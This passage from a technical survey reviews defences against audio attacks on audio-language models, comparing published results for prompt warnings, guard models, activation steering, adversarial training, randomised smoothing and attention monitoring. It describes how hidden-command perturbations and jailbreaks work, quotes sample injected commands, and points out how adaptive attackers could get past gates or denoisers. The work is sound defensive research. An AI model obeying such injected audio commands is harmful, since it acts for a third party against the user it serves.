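The top four rows give the attack success rate as judged by a language model, and the bottom three give the share of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. In the retest, ALMGuard did not lower the unsafe rate on any of the three collections. It increased over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests) by 12 percentage points, from an already high 36.8%.

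The retest contradicts the original results less than the table suggests. The three collections consist largely of jailbreaks that work through meaning, such as rephrased requests, other languages or dialogue between several speakers. ALMGuard was weak against such attacks from the start, as its result on PAP-Audio shows. Liao and colleagues also retrained it on their own data and had a competing method to promote. Together, the results suggest that ALMGuard can suppress sounds that attackers compute without knowing about it, but that this ability doesn't carry over to jailbreaks in general.

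Hidden commands would pose a further problem for ALMGuard, though neither team tested this. ALMGuard pushes the model towards one fixed refusal. Two of AudioHijack's six kinds of misbehaviour are a refusal and a claim to hear nothing, so that push could help the attacker. A defender could optimise for some other response, but a model that receives a hidden command should still do what the user asked, which changes with every request.

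## Warnings in the prompt, self-checks and separate guard models

Instead of cleaning the sound, a developer can warn the model in its prompt to ignore commands in a recording, have the model check whether its own answer fits the request, or use a second model to search the recording or the answer for harmful content. Unlike defences that read the main model's internal activations, these three don't require access to its weights, so a company that rents the model over the internet can use them.

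### Warnings in the prompt

A warning is extra text in the system prompt or next to the user's request. The model processes the warning together with the request and the recording, and must still determine which instructions to follow.

Chen and colleagues tested a warning, which they call an in-context defence, on Voxtral-Mini. It described hidden-command attacks and gave two short examples. In the harmless one, a user asks which language a speaker is using and the assistant answers that it is Spanish. In the other, a user asks for a transcript and the assistant replies "Sure. Delete all emails." The warning ended with an instruction to ignore any injected commands. When they played the model recordings made to attack the undefended version, the success rate, judged by behaviour, fell by less than 7 percentage points for every kind of misbehaviour except refusals and phishing.

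Phishing, which needs an exact web link, also lost the most in the move to Voxtral-Small, so any change in conditions may weaken it, regardless of the warning's wording. There is no equally obvious explanation for refusals.

A warning in the prompt can help if the model recognises a command in the recording. AudioHijack's perturbations contain little that the model could recognise as a command, because they directly raise the probability of certain words in the answer. They also work alongside requests that were not used to create them, so they may work despite a warning, which is just more text in the prompt.

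Warnings did better against a less general attack, the rude-refusal attack, in which a third party plays a sound just after the user has finished speaking. The paper on that attack reports tests of two warnings on Qwen2-Audio. Self-Reminder wraps the request in text that reminds the model to answer responsibly. In-Context Defense, which despite its name is a different prompt from the one above, shows the model harmful questions paired with refusals. The table gives the share of trials in which the reply began with the attacker's phrase. Every sound also contained a perturbation.

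| Sound played after the request | No warning | Self-Reminder | In-Context Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken instruction to give the rude refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same instruction, speeded up | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless speech | 100% | 24.4% | 8.6% |
| Sound effect | 100% | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| Music | 100% | 39.1% | 22.9% |

The warnings failed completely when the sound contained a spoken instruction, but helped when it contained only a perturbation. The researchers suggest that the warnings failed because Qwen2-Audio didn't consider one swear word irresponsible and none of the examples showed it refusing such a request.

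The drop in the other rows probably comes more from the fragility of the perturbations than from the meaning of the warnings. The team seems to have made each perturbation for a single user request. On a related model, such perturbations almost never worked after a different request, so any added text might have disrupted them. An attacker who expected a warning could include it when optimising the perturbation.

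Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested prompt warnings as a defence against inserted sounds that anyone can hear. In one attack, the user types a question about a recording, and the attacker adds a clearly spoken question on a related point to the audio. The user might ask about the limitations of some software while the inserted voice asks about its strengths. The attack succeeds if the model answers the attacker's question. A language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched those of human volunteers on more than 80% of a sample.

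| Model | Success without a warning | Success with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 90% | 68% |
| SALMONN | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 8% | 2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6% | 4% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the defence would work in practice, because Hou and colleagues wrote a separate warning for each type of attack, and a real developer doesn't know which attack is coming. Even these tailored warnings made almost no difference to GPT-4o-audio-preview, a 2024 model that nearly always answered the inserted question.

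Results for the other attacks were just as uneven. One added background noise, such as a flushing toilet that led a model to place an office conversation in a bathroom. The warning changed this attack's success rate by 5 points at most, and made Qwen-omni-turbo slightly less resistant. Another attack misled models rating sound quality with the claim that a poor recording was the benchmark for the top score. Against this attack, the warning raised Qwen-omni-turbo's score on a robustness index from 0.04 to 0.25, out of a maximum of 1. Speaking the warning aloud, alone or alongside the written version, improved resistance to the noises and the inserted questions by no more than 7 points.

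A warning also relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which the inserted question exploits. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to follow instructions better, all three became more vulnerable to the inserted question. The attack's success rate on SALMONN rose from 52% to 73%. Better instruction-following might help a model follow a warning, but it also makes the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

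### Asking the model to check its own answer

In a self-check, the model first answers as usual. It is then given the user's instruction and its own answer in a second prompt, and must judge whether the answer reflects injected commands. The second prompt leaves out the recording, so the perturbation can't affect this step directly.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Voxtral-Mini and called it self-reflection detection. It caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases. If a service received 10,000 clips and 10 were attacks, the check would catch about 3 of them and raise about 400 false alarms. Token masking would catch about 8 of the 10 attacks but raise about 2,100 false alarms.

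The self-check missed almost all forced refusals and claims to hear nothing. If a user asks which language a speaker is using and the model replies "The audio is empty," that answer would be sensible for a silent clip, and the checker has no recording to compare it with. "Sorry, I'm unable to help" is equally hard to fault, because models sometimes refuse ordinary requests and the reply doesn't carry out anyone else's command. The self-check more often caught overtly malicious answers, such as a prize link or a sudden promise to talk like a pirate, which have no plausible connection to the question.

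Voxtral-Mini has only 3 billion parameters, so a more capable checker might catch more of the strange answers. It would still struggle with refusals and claims of silence, because the text it receives doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge them. Giving it the recording would supply that evidence but would also expose it to the perturbation. For claims of silence, an ordinary program could measure whether the clip contains sound. A forced refusal is harder to detect, though a product could check whether a different model also refuses the request.

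When the model can use tools, self-checks and requests for the user's confirmation have to come before the tool call. A self-check that runs after the model has sent an email, for example, can only report the damage.

### Moderating the words

A guard model is a separate classifier that decides whether a request or an answer breaks a content policy. Most guard models work on text. To use one with audio, a developer can have it check a transcript of the recording before the main model receives the audio, check the main model's written answer, or do both.

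If a perturbation leaves the words in a meeting recording unchanged, the altered and original recordings have the same transcript, so no text classifier can tell them apart. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, so a perturbation made for Qwen2-Audio might also garble a Whisper transcript. That could help expose an attack, but a defender can't count on it.

Moderating the answer works if the answer is harmful. The rude-refusal study also tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, which labels a request and its answer as safe or unsafe. It flagged 94–100% of successful jailbreaks, but also 50–100% of failed ones, partly because it treated replies that only repeated the harmful request as unsafe. It detected none of the rude refusals, which contained one swear word but nothing that its policy covers. Most of AudioHijack's target answers also contain nothing that the policy covers.

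### Guards that take sound as input

Some newer guard models process the recording directly. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to judge speech, other sounds and the typed request together. The resulting model, SALMONN-Guard, refuses harmful requests and passes everything else to the main model.

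Yang and colleagues built their guard model to stop audio jailbreaks that text moderation misses. Their test collection, SACRED-Bench, which Liao and colleagues also used to retest ALMGuard, contains three kinds of recording. One lays harmful speech over harmless speech, and another plays harmful sounds behind harmless speech. The third turns a harmful request into a conversation between two people, followed by a typed question about how to make "the device mentioned in the discussion". The question is harmless by itself, so a text filter that checks only the question lets it through.

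Attacks from this collection succeeded 66% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety features on, and about 20% of the time with SALMONN-Guard. A conversation counted as a success if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the model had complied with the request. A mixed recording counted as a success if the model failed to recognise the audio as harmful, for example by approving it for a five-year-old.

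The 20% figure does not measure false alarms, because every recording in the collection is harmful and a guard that blocked everything would score 0%. SALMONN-Guard may well block too much, since its training data contained 8,545 harmful samples and only 1,828 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues drew the harmful topics for training and testing from different sources but used the same three ways of combining sounds in both. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the guard can handle new topics than that it can handle new methods of attack.

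All the attacks in the collection are fully audible and none uses an optimised perturbation, so there is no evidence that SALMONN-Guard detects attacks that do. The guard might itself be vulnerable to such attacks, since Yang and colleagues built it from the Qwen2.5-Omni model family, on which the jailbreaks in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* usually worked.

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, split the task between two smaller components that can run at the same time. SoundGuard works on the waveform and scores cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice, gunfire or a scream. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the text to TextGuard, a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned to score topics such as fraud and misinformation. A list of rules then combines the scores. A rule r applies when

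s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound cue k in the rule, and c_j ≥ τ_j for every topic j in the rule

Here s_k is the score for a sound cue, c_j is the score for a topic, and each τ is a threshold. Each rule allows a clip, blocks it or sends it for review. Suppose a rule blocks misinformation in a celebrity's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A clip that scores 0.8 for the voice and 0.7 for the topic is blocked. If an ordinary speaker reads the same words and the voice score falls to 0.1, the rule doesn't apply. A developer can change the rules without retraining either component.

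Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, both of which they prompted to act as guards. Average accuracy over seven tests was 0.871 for AudioGuard, 0.740 for Gemini 3 and 0.672 for GPT-Audio. Most of AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 came from the three tests in their new benchmark, where AudioGuard averaged 0.87 and Gemini 3 averaged 0.61. On the four existing tests, AudioGuard averaged 0.88 and Gemini 3 averaged 0.84. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip and Gemini 3 took 3.2, but the comparison is rough because AudioGuard ran on a local processor and Gemini 3 ran over the internet.

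One of the existing tests used AdvWave, the computed-sound jailbreak that Kang and Li helped develop. AudioGuard classified 95.3% of the clips correctly, and GPT-Audio 91.8%. AudioGuard's score is weak evidence that it can detect perturbations, because the harmful request is still in the speech and TextGuard can find it in the transcript. Kang and colleagues did not test hidden commands, and SoundGuard's cues concern voices and harmful noises. Adding a cue for perturbations would require training examples, and AudioHijack's perturbations resemble room echo, which many harmless recordings also contain.

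### Warnings and guards on the same attacks

Two studies each compared these defences against audio jailbreaks under shared conditions. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three warning prompts and two filters on the answer, Llama Guard and a Microsoft Azure moderation service, using 12 audio-language models and eight kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o judged whether the jailbreaks succeeded. On average, the warnings improved safety by 11.3% and the filters by 11.4%. The warnings also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

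Both approaches struggled against attacks that keep trying until something works. One such attack, Best-of-N, generated 600 randomly edited versions of each spoken request. If a defence stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one of 600 getting through would be 1 − 0.99^600, or 99.8%. This matters less for hidden commands, because a third party rarely gets 600 attempts at someone else's assistant. But if the model and the guard are public, the third party can test attempts on their own copy first.

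*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning prompt with VoiceShield, a guard built on Whisper that screens incoming audio. The table gives averages over ten open models. A language model judged both the attacks and the refusals.

| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
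| Jailbreak prompt spoken plainly | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request framed as fiction or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 edits to the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The first six rows give the attack success rate and the last gives over-refusal. VoiceShield almost eliminated plainly spoken jailbreaks but barely affected attackers who could try different voices. The warning helped against every attack, but with it the models refused nearly half of harmless requests. When the attack is a hidden command, these refusals could even help the attacker, as could ALMGuard's push towards refusal.

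There is still a good case for these defences. A warning adds only a little text to the prompt, and VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per request. When it blocked a request, it saved time overall, because the main model never had to answer. Plainly spoken attacks are also the easiest to make, since anyone with a microphone can try one, while AudioHijack requires the weights of a suitable model and considerable skill. A defence that stops only plainly spoken attacks therefore still stops many possible attackers.

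Some of the disguised speech that Liu and colleagues used against commercial agents was in a foreign language, which a transcript might expose. Kang and colleagues found that training TextGuard only on English examples improved its classification in all 17 languages they tested. But even a clearly transcribed command can get past a guard that checks for harmful content. "Send my calendar to this address" is an acceptable request when the user makes it. To catch it in someone else's recording, a guard would have to identify who gave the instruction, but Llama Guard, SALMONN-Guard and AudioGuard all classify content instead. In voice chat, where the user's own commands also arrive as sound, the words alone may not show who gave the instruction.

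## Reading, correcting and retraining the model's internals

AudioHijack can leave both the transcript and the answer looking normal, so checking the words may not reveal the attack. However, its perturbation can change the answer only by changing the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. A defender who runs the model can record those numbers, look for signs of an attack and overwrite some of them before the answer appears. They can also retrain the model so that perturbations affect it less. Both approaches require access to the model's weights.

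Most of this research concerns audio jailbreaks. The usual method looks for signs of a harmful request and then pushes the model to refuse. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARGUS* that injected commands are often harmless in content, so this method doesn't stop them. A jailbreak defence is more likely to work against injected commands if it responds to the perturbation or to whose instruction the model is following, because neither depends on what the command asks for.

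### Patching the neurons that react to noise

SPIRIT, the defence that Djanibekov and colleagues propose, responds to the perturbation. They suppose that an attack works mainly through a small share of neurons that are unusually sensitive to noise. A neuron here is one unit in a layer, and it has one activation for each position in the sequence. To find the sensitive neurons, they run the model on a clean recording and on the attacked version, then calculate how much each neuron changes on average:

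ΔA(i, l) = (1/N) · Σ_n | A(i, l, x_n + δ_n) − A(i, l, x_n) |

A(i, l, x_n) is the activation of neuron i in layer l at position n of the clean input, δ_n is the perturbation there, and N is the number of positions. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on the clean recording and 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 on the attacked one. The differences are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2, so its score is 1.0. A neuron that barely reacts might score 0.05. Djanibekov and colleagues rank the neurons by this score and edit only the top few per cent, either in the audio encoder or in the language model. They compare three edits:

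- patching, which replaces the activation with the one from the clean recording: A(x + δ) ← A(x);
- bias addition, which adds 1 to the activation: A(x + δ) ← A(x + δ) + 1;
- pruning, which sets the activation to zero: A(x + δ) ← 0.

The table shows some of the results on Qwen2-Audio, scored in the same way as the team's tests of noise and denoising.

| Defence | Neurons edited | Jailbreaks blocked | Answer score |
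|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser alone | – | 99.2% | 6.28 |
| Patching, audio encoder | 10% | 99.9% | 6.41 |
| Patching, language model | 5% | 96.3% | 6.80 |
| Patching, language model | 20% | 99.1% | 6.83 |
| Bias addition, audio encoder | 0.1% | 100% | 5.97 |
| Pruning, language model | 20% | 90.4% | 5.64 |

Patching in the language model looks like the best choice, and it is the basis for the paper's headline claim of up to 99% robustness with negligible loss of usefulness. Bias addition blocked every jailbreak, but it also raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.6% to 86%. The blocking rate can be very misleading because it counts garbled replies as blocked attacks.

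The two results for patching come from different set-ups. To measure protection, Djanibekov and colleagues took the patches from the original recording of each spoken request, before the attacker altered it. The undefended model had complied with none of these clean requests, so patching restored part of a run that would have ended without compliance anyway. Restoring 5% of the neurons was usually enough to prevent compliance, which is still informative. But a real defender receives only the altered recording, so could not take patches from the clean one.

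To score usefulness, the team instead took the patches from a denoised copy of each recording, as a real defender would have to. They did not measure how many jailbreaks the model blocks with these patches. It might block many, since the denoiser alone blocks nearly all of them, but then most of the protection would come from the denoiser. Patching would mainly reduce the harm that denoising does to answers. Patching helps less with transcription. On clear speech, the word error rate was 3.40% with the denoiser and between 3.15% and 3.66% with patching in the language model.

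The attacks were also static, because the attacker optimised the perturbations against the undefended model. Djanibekov and colleagues describe this attacker as highly capable, able to compute gradients through the target model, and argue that a defence that stops it will stop weaker ones. However, an attacker who expected the denoiser could look for a perturbation that survives it, and the patches would then carry the attack back into the model. The "Hey Qwen" noise survived denoising even though nobody had optimised it for that.

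Patching could in principle help against hidden commands, because it restores what the clean recording would have produced, including a proper answer to the user, but nobody has reported testing this. The defence would need a filter that can remove AudioHijack's room-like echo, and a denoiser built for background noise may leave most of that echo in place. It also needs about three times the usual computation, not counting the denoising.

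### Steering and reshaping towards refusal

In activation steering, the defender computes one vector in advance and adds it to the model's activations on every run, without needing a clean copy. In text models, researchers often use the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones as the vector.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes audio-language models less safe. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 51.6% of harmful spoken questions, as judged by a language model. Two versions of ordinary steering raised the rate to 84.0% and 90.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the large distance between harmful and harmless speech in the model's internal space. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the two kinds of speech scored 0.06, whereas the same questions as text scored 0.67.

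They therefore derive the direction from text. They run the model on harmful spoken questions twice, once as usual and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to the typed prompt. The average difference between the two runs gives a vector v that points towards refusal. Adding v as it stands would also make the model refuse harmless questions, so they remove the part of v that lies along the main directions in which harmless activations vary:

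v′ = v − U Uᵀ v, and then h ← h + α · v′

The columns of U are those main directions, h is a layer's activation vector, and α sets the strength of the push. In two dimensions, for example, if harmless activations vary mainly along the first axis and v is (3, 4), then v′ is (0, 4).

Steering with v′ cut the rate of harmful answers on Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 10.8%. The drop was smaller on some newer models, from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% on Voxtral-Mini, which Chen and colleagues used for many of their AudioHijack tests. Lin and colleagues had people check 500 of the judge's verdicts, which included 43 safe replies marked harmful and only 3 harmful replies marked safe. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than reported.

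The paper also reports tests under perturbations and what it calls adaptive attacks. One attack keeps rephrasing a request until it works, then converts the result to speech. Over 50 requests, it succeeded 58% of the time against undefended Kimi-Audio and 10% with steering. Perturbations of the waveform succeeded 24.4% of the time against undefended Qwen2-Audio and 6.0% with steering. But the same questions succeeded more than twice as often without any perturbation, so these perturbations hindered the attacker. Random noise had a similar success rate, 27.2%. The description of the tests doesn't mention optimising a perturbation with the steering switched on, which is what an attacker who knew about the steering would do.

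Instead of adding a vector on every run, a developer can retrain the model so that its activations already lie where the vector would have moved them. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, did this with 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless twins. In one pair, the harmful question asks how to teach a dog to kill cats and its twin asks how to teach it to befriend them. They worked with Qwen models, which typically open a refusal with "I", as in "I'm sorry". They calculated which changes in the last layer's output make "I" more likely as the first word, and combined these into a vector Δ. They then trained the model to minimise

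Σ_d ‖ V_new(d) − V_target(d) ‖² + ‖ θ − θ₀ ‖²

V_new(d) is the retrained model's last-layer output for question d. The target is the original output plus Δ if the question is harmful, or minus Δ if it is harmless. The last term penalises large changes from the original weights θ₀ to the new weights θ, because they can damage other abilities.

Yang and colleagues' retraining cut the share of harmful responses Qwen2-Audio gave to spoken questions with a typed instruction from 28.1% to 5.9%. Over-refusal rose by an average of only 0.88 percentage points across three models. The test used plain harmful questions, and Yang and colleagues say that jailbreaks and adversarial attacks may still pose a risk. Lin and colleagues retrained Qwen2-Audio in the same way with just 100 examples and found no benefit, which they suggest was mainly due to the small amount of data.

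### AEGIS and the gap between risk and refusal

AEGIS (Liao et al., September 2026) steers the model only when an internal signal suggests danger. Liao and colleagues first asked whether jailbreaks succeed because the model fails to detect that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway.

Liao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of each layer of the language model. Each probe had to distinguish harmful recordings that the model had answered unsafely from harmless recordings it had answered safely. They also estimated, at each layer, how likely the model was to begin a refusal. In Qwen2-Audio, the probes separated the two groups increasingly well in the middle and late layers, but the probability of a refusal stayed near zero even in the last layers. The other five models showed a similar pattern, which the researchers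 call the risk-to-refusal gap.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, but not that the model represents the difference as harm. The harmful recordings include disguised requests and conversations between several speakers, while the harmless training examples are synthesised prompts, so a probe could partly be detecting differences in style. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are proxies and may not fully capture the model's safety mechanisms.

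AEGIS turns the probe's finding into a defence with two small trained components, and leaves the original model unchanged. The first is a risk gate, a small network that converts the activations of one middle layer into a score g between 0 and 1. The second is a set of adapters in the later layers, which change the activations there:

h ← h + α · g · B(A(h))

A and B are small trained matrices that produce the correction, and α sets its strength. The adapters stay off if g is below a threshold. Above it, AEGIS raises α step by step until the output meets a set criterion for refusal. During training, a small penalty on g discourages the gate from reacting to harmless inputs.

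Across six models and three collections of jailbreaks, the average share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe fell from 17.9% to 0.4% with training data that included examples from the same collections. When Liao and colleagues left the tested collection out of training, the average was 2.6%, which is a better guide to performance on new attacks. Some results were weaker than this average. On Voxtral-Small, the unsafe rate fell only from 22.8% to 13.2% on one collection and from 18.9% to 10.3% on another.

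The paper describes the increase in over-refusal as marginal. With all collections in training, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. On Voxtral-Small they more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The increase is much larger without the gate. On Qwen2-Audio, over-refusal rose by 21.9 points with the adapters always on, compared with 5.3 with the gate. However, the harmless test prompts were single spoken requests, while one of the jailbreak collections consists of conversations between several speakers, so the test does not show how often the gate would react to a harmless meeting.

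Liao and colleagues also retrained SARSteer and representation reshaping on their own data and compared them on Qwen2-Audio. The first three columns show the unsafe rate according to Llama Guard 3, and the last shows the change in over-refusal in percentage points. They trained AEGIS without the collection it was tested on.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
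| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| Representation reshaping | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 |
| SARSteer | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 |

In this comparison, SARSteer made Qwen2-Audio refuse about 78% of harmless prompts, up from 37%. This is surprising because the SARSteer paper reports that the method makes refusals more selective. The different training data may explain part of the discrepancy, and the team that ran the comparison has a competing method. Independent evidence is scarce. Feng and colleagues survey SPIRIT, SARSteer, ARGUS and representation reshaping, but their experiments cover only a guard model and a warning prompt.

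Liao and colleagues state that they did not test adaptive attacks against their defence. The gate is an obvious target because it is a neural network like the rest of the model. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through it and look for a perturbation that keeps g low while still producing the answer they want.

Hidden commands would be a problem for AEGIS even without such an attacker. It trains its gate on harmful requests and, like ALMGuard, can respond only with a refusal. A defender could retrain the gate on recordings with hidden commands, but the user would still get a refusal instead of an answer.

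### Steering towards the user's instruction

Lu and colleagues instead steer the model back to the user's request. They studied commands hidden in images, video and audio. For audio, they inserted a command, spoken by a synthetic voice, at the beginning, middle or end of a recording. Anyone listening could hear the command, and the attacker had no access to the model's weights.

They ran Kimi-Audio on each recording with one of two answers already attached, either the correct answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted. From the activations at the last token, they trained a probe for each layer to tell the two cases apart:

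P(attacker) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the layer's activation vector, w and b are the probe's weights and bias, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The vector w points from following the user towards following the attacker. To defend the model, they move the activations in the opposite direction as it generates each token:

a ← a − α · w / ‖w‖

The probes were nearly 100% accurate in most layers, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents which instruction it is following. That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because the input already included the answer. A correct answer about a recording looks quite different from an answer to an unrelated command, so the probes may have learned to recognise the answers. The steering results are stronger evidence, because moving the activations one way made the model follow the user more often, and moving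 them the other way made it follow the attacker more often.

Steering the model strongly enough reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero, but the model then answered fewer of the user's questions correctly than it did on recordings without an attack. Some of the damage occurred because the steering direction partly overlapped with one that makes the model worse in general. The probes also showed that several independent directions separate the two behaviours. ARGUS, the full defence, searches among these for one that does less damage. It steers only when a detector finds an injected command, adjusts the strength to the input, and checks the answer afterwards. Lu and colleagues report that it stops almost all injected commands.

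This is closer to what a defence against hidden commands needs, because it can work even when the command is harmless, and the user still gets an answer. It may not work as well against AudioHijack. A spoken command gives the model a second instruction, which the steering can suppress, but AudioHijack directly raises the probability of certain words and may leave no second instruction to suppress. Lu and colleagues argue that their defence would be difficult to bypass without the model's weights, but AudioHijack's attacker has the weights of an open model. Another possible signal, the balance of attention between the audio and the user's request, doesn't depend on the attacker's command being present as an instruction.

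### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. Alexos, Peri and colleagues, in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, a conference paper from August 2025, applied this to speech models. For a harmful spoken question x, training has two steps:

1. Find a perturbation δ that makes the current model likely to comply: minimise −log p(compliance | x + δ) over δ.
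2. Adjust the weights θ so that the model refuses the attacked recording: minimise −log p(refusal | x + δ) over θ.

Old perturbations stop working as the weights change, so the developer has to compute new ones throughout training. Alexos and colleagues alternated these rounds with ordinary training on harmless questions to keep the model helpful. They used 4 hours of harmful speech and 150 hours of harmless speech, all synthetic.

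They built two speech models around language models with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they gave other copies ordinary safety training, with the same harmful questions but without perturbations. They then ran new attacks on each finished model, computing gradients through the defended model, which makes the results more meaningful than those from static attacks. The table gives the share of replies that a language model judged safe under the strongest attack.

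| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training, best result | 33.3% | 71.2% |

Without an attack, the larger model gave safe replies 97.0% of the time after ordinary safety training and 100% after adversarial training. Ordinary safety training therefore lost half its effect under attack, while adversarial training lost less than a third. Model size also made a large difference, since even the best version of the smaller model gave unsafe replies two thirds of the time.

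The test used only 66 questions, so the gap between 48.5% and 71.2% is 15 questions. In a check on 100 examples, the judge also caught only 65% of the replies that people had labelled unsafe. If the same held for the main test, and the judge never flagged a safe reply, the attack on the larger model would have succeeded about 44% of the time instead of 29%. Alexos and colleagues also tested with the same type of attack they used in training. Models often cope better with the attack they trained on than with others, and these results don't show how the method would handle a perturbation disguised as echo. The team did not measure over-refusal, since they scored replies only to harmful questions.

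The idea could extend to hidden commands. In the second step, the developer would train the model to answer the user's real request instead of refusing, so the method wouldn't need harmful content. Computing time would be a serious obstacle. AudioHijack takes half an hour per perturbation, so a single round of training on 6,600 recordings, the size of Alexos and colleagues' harmful set, would take 3,300 hours. A developer would have to use faster, weaker attacks and hope that the protection carried over to stronger ones.

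### What randomised smoothing can prove

The defences above have stopped particular attacks, but none has been proven to stop better ones. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof, within limits. The defender makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common output. If that output leads by a wide margin, a small perturbation to the recording can't change it, however well the attacker knows the system.

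Adding noise without the vote gives no such guarantee. *SpeechGuard* (2024), an early study of perturbation attacks on speech models, used plain added noise as a defence, and later work has used this defence mainly as a baseline.

The proof is simplest for a recogniser that chooses from a fixed list of commands. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, one for each number in the waveform. No perturbation smaller than R can change the winning command, where

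R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy produces the winning command, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.01, "play the song" wins with a probability of 99%, and "unlock the door" comes second with 1%. Then R is about 0.023.

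R is so small that an attacker who spread the change evenly over the 32,000 numbers in a two-second clip could alter each by only 0.00013 before the guarantee ran out. AudioHijack's changes are far larger. For fifteen seconds of speech at a typical level of 0.1, the difference that Chen and colleagues measured corresponds to a size of about 1.7, more than 70 times R, excluding the reverberation itself. More noise would increase R if the model still recognised the speech, but noise quickly makes recognition worse. The vote also takes a lot of computation, because the defender needs nearly 700 runs that all agree to establish with 99.9% confidence that the winner's probability is at least 99%.

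Full transcripts are harder to protect than single commands, because noise changes small words and splits the vote among near-identical versions. Open-ended answers are harder still, because an audio-language model can describe the same song in thousands of ways, so even the most common wording may be rare. If that wording had a probability of 3% and the next most common had 2%, R would fall to about 0.0009 at the same noise level, 27 times smaller than in the example with commands.

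A defender can avoid this by voting on a property of the answer instead of its wording, such as whether the model calls the email tool. With only two possible outcomes, one of them can again win by a wide margin. The proof then covers only that property. A small perturbation can't make the system send an email that it would not have sent for the original recording, but it might still add a false claim or a malicious link to the answer. The proof also doesn't help if the original recording already contained a plainly spoken command, because smoothing guarantees only that a small perturbation won't change the outcome, whether or not the user wanted that outcome.

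## Monitoring where the model's attention goes

When AudioHijack succeeds, the model's attention shifts from the user's request towards the recording. Chen and colleagues built a detector based on this shift. It separated attacked clips from harmless ones far better than WaveGuard, token masking or the self-check. Detection doesn't depend on the content of the command, so in principle the detector can flag a false claim that a clip is silent as readily as a malicious link.

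### How the shift arises

Chen and colleagues mapped the attention weights in Voxtral-Mini for an unaltered recording and for recordings altered in four ways. They attached the attacker's desired response to each recording, including the unaltered one, which would not have led to that response. They then measured the attention from the response's tokens to the audio and to the user's request. Differences between the maps should therefore come from the audio, not the wording of the answer.

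The request clearly received more attention than the audio when the recording was unaltered, and also when Chen and colleagues optimised a perturbation against a single request with no explicit reward for attention. When they added the reward, the audio received slightly more attention than the request. Optimising against many requests without the reward produced a similar shift, and doing both produced a much larger one.

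An attacker who wants a perturbation to work with unknown requests shifts the model's attention without trying to. Chen and colleagues explain that optimising against many requests encourages the model to discount what the user says. The perturbation has to produce the same answer whether the user wants a summary, a translation or the name of a song, so the answer can't depend much on the request.

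The map for the single-request perturbation suggests a gap in this defence. Such perturbations often fail on other requests, but some products send the same instruction with every recording. An attacker who knows that a meeting assistant always asks for a summary could optimise for that request, and might shift the model's attention much less. Chen and colleagues don't report how well their detector handles this case.

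### From attention weights to a verdict

For one layer l and head h, the average attention from the response to the audio is

W_audio(l, h) = (1 / |Q|) · Σ_(q in Q) Σ_(k in K) W_(l,h)(q, k)

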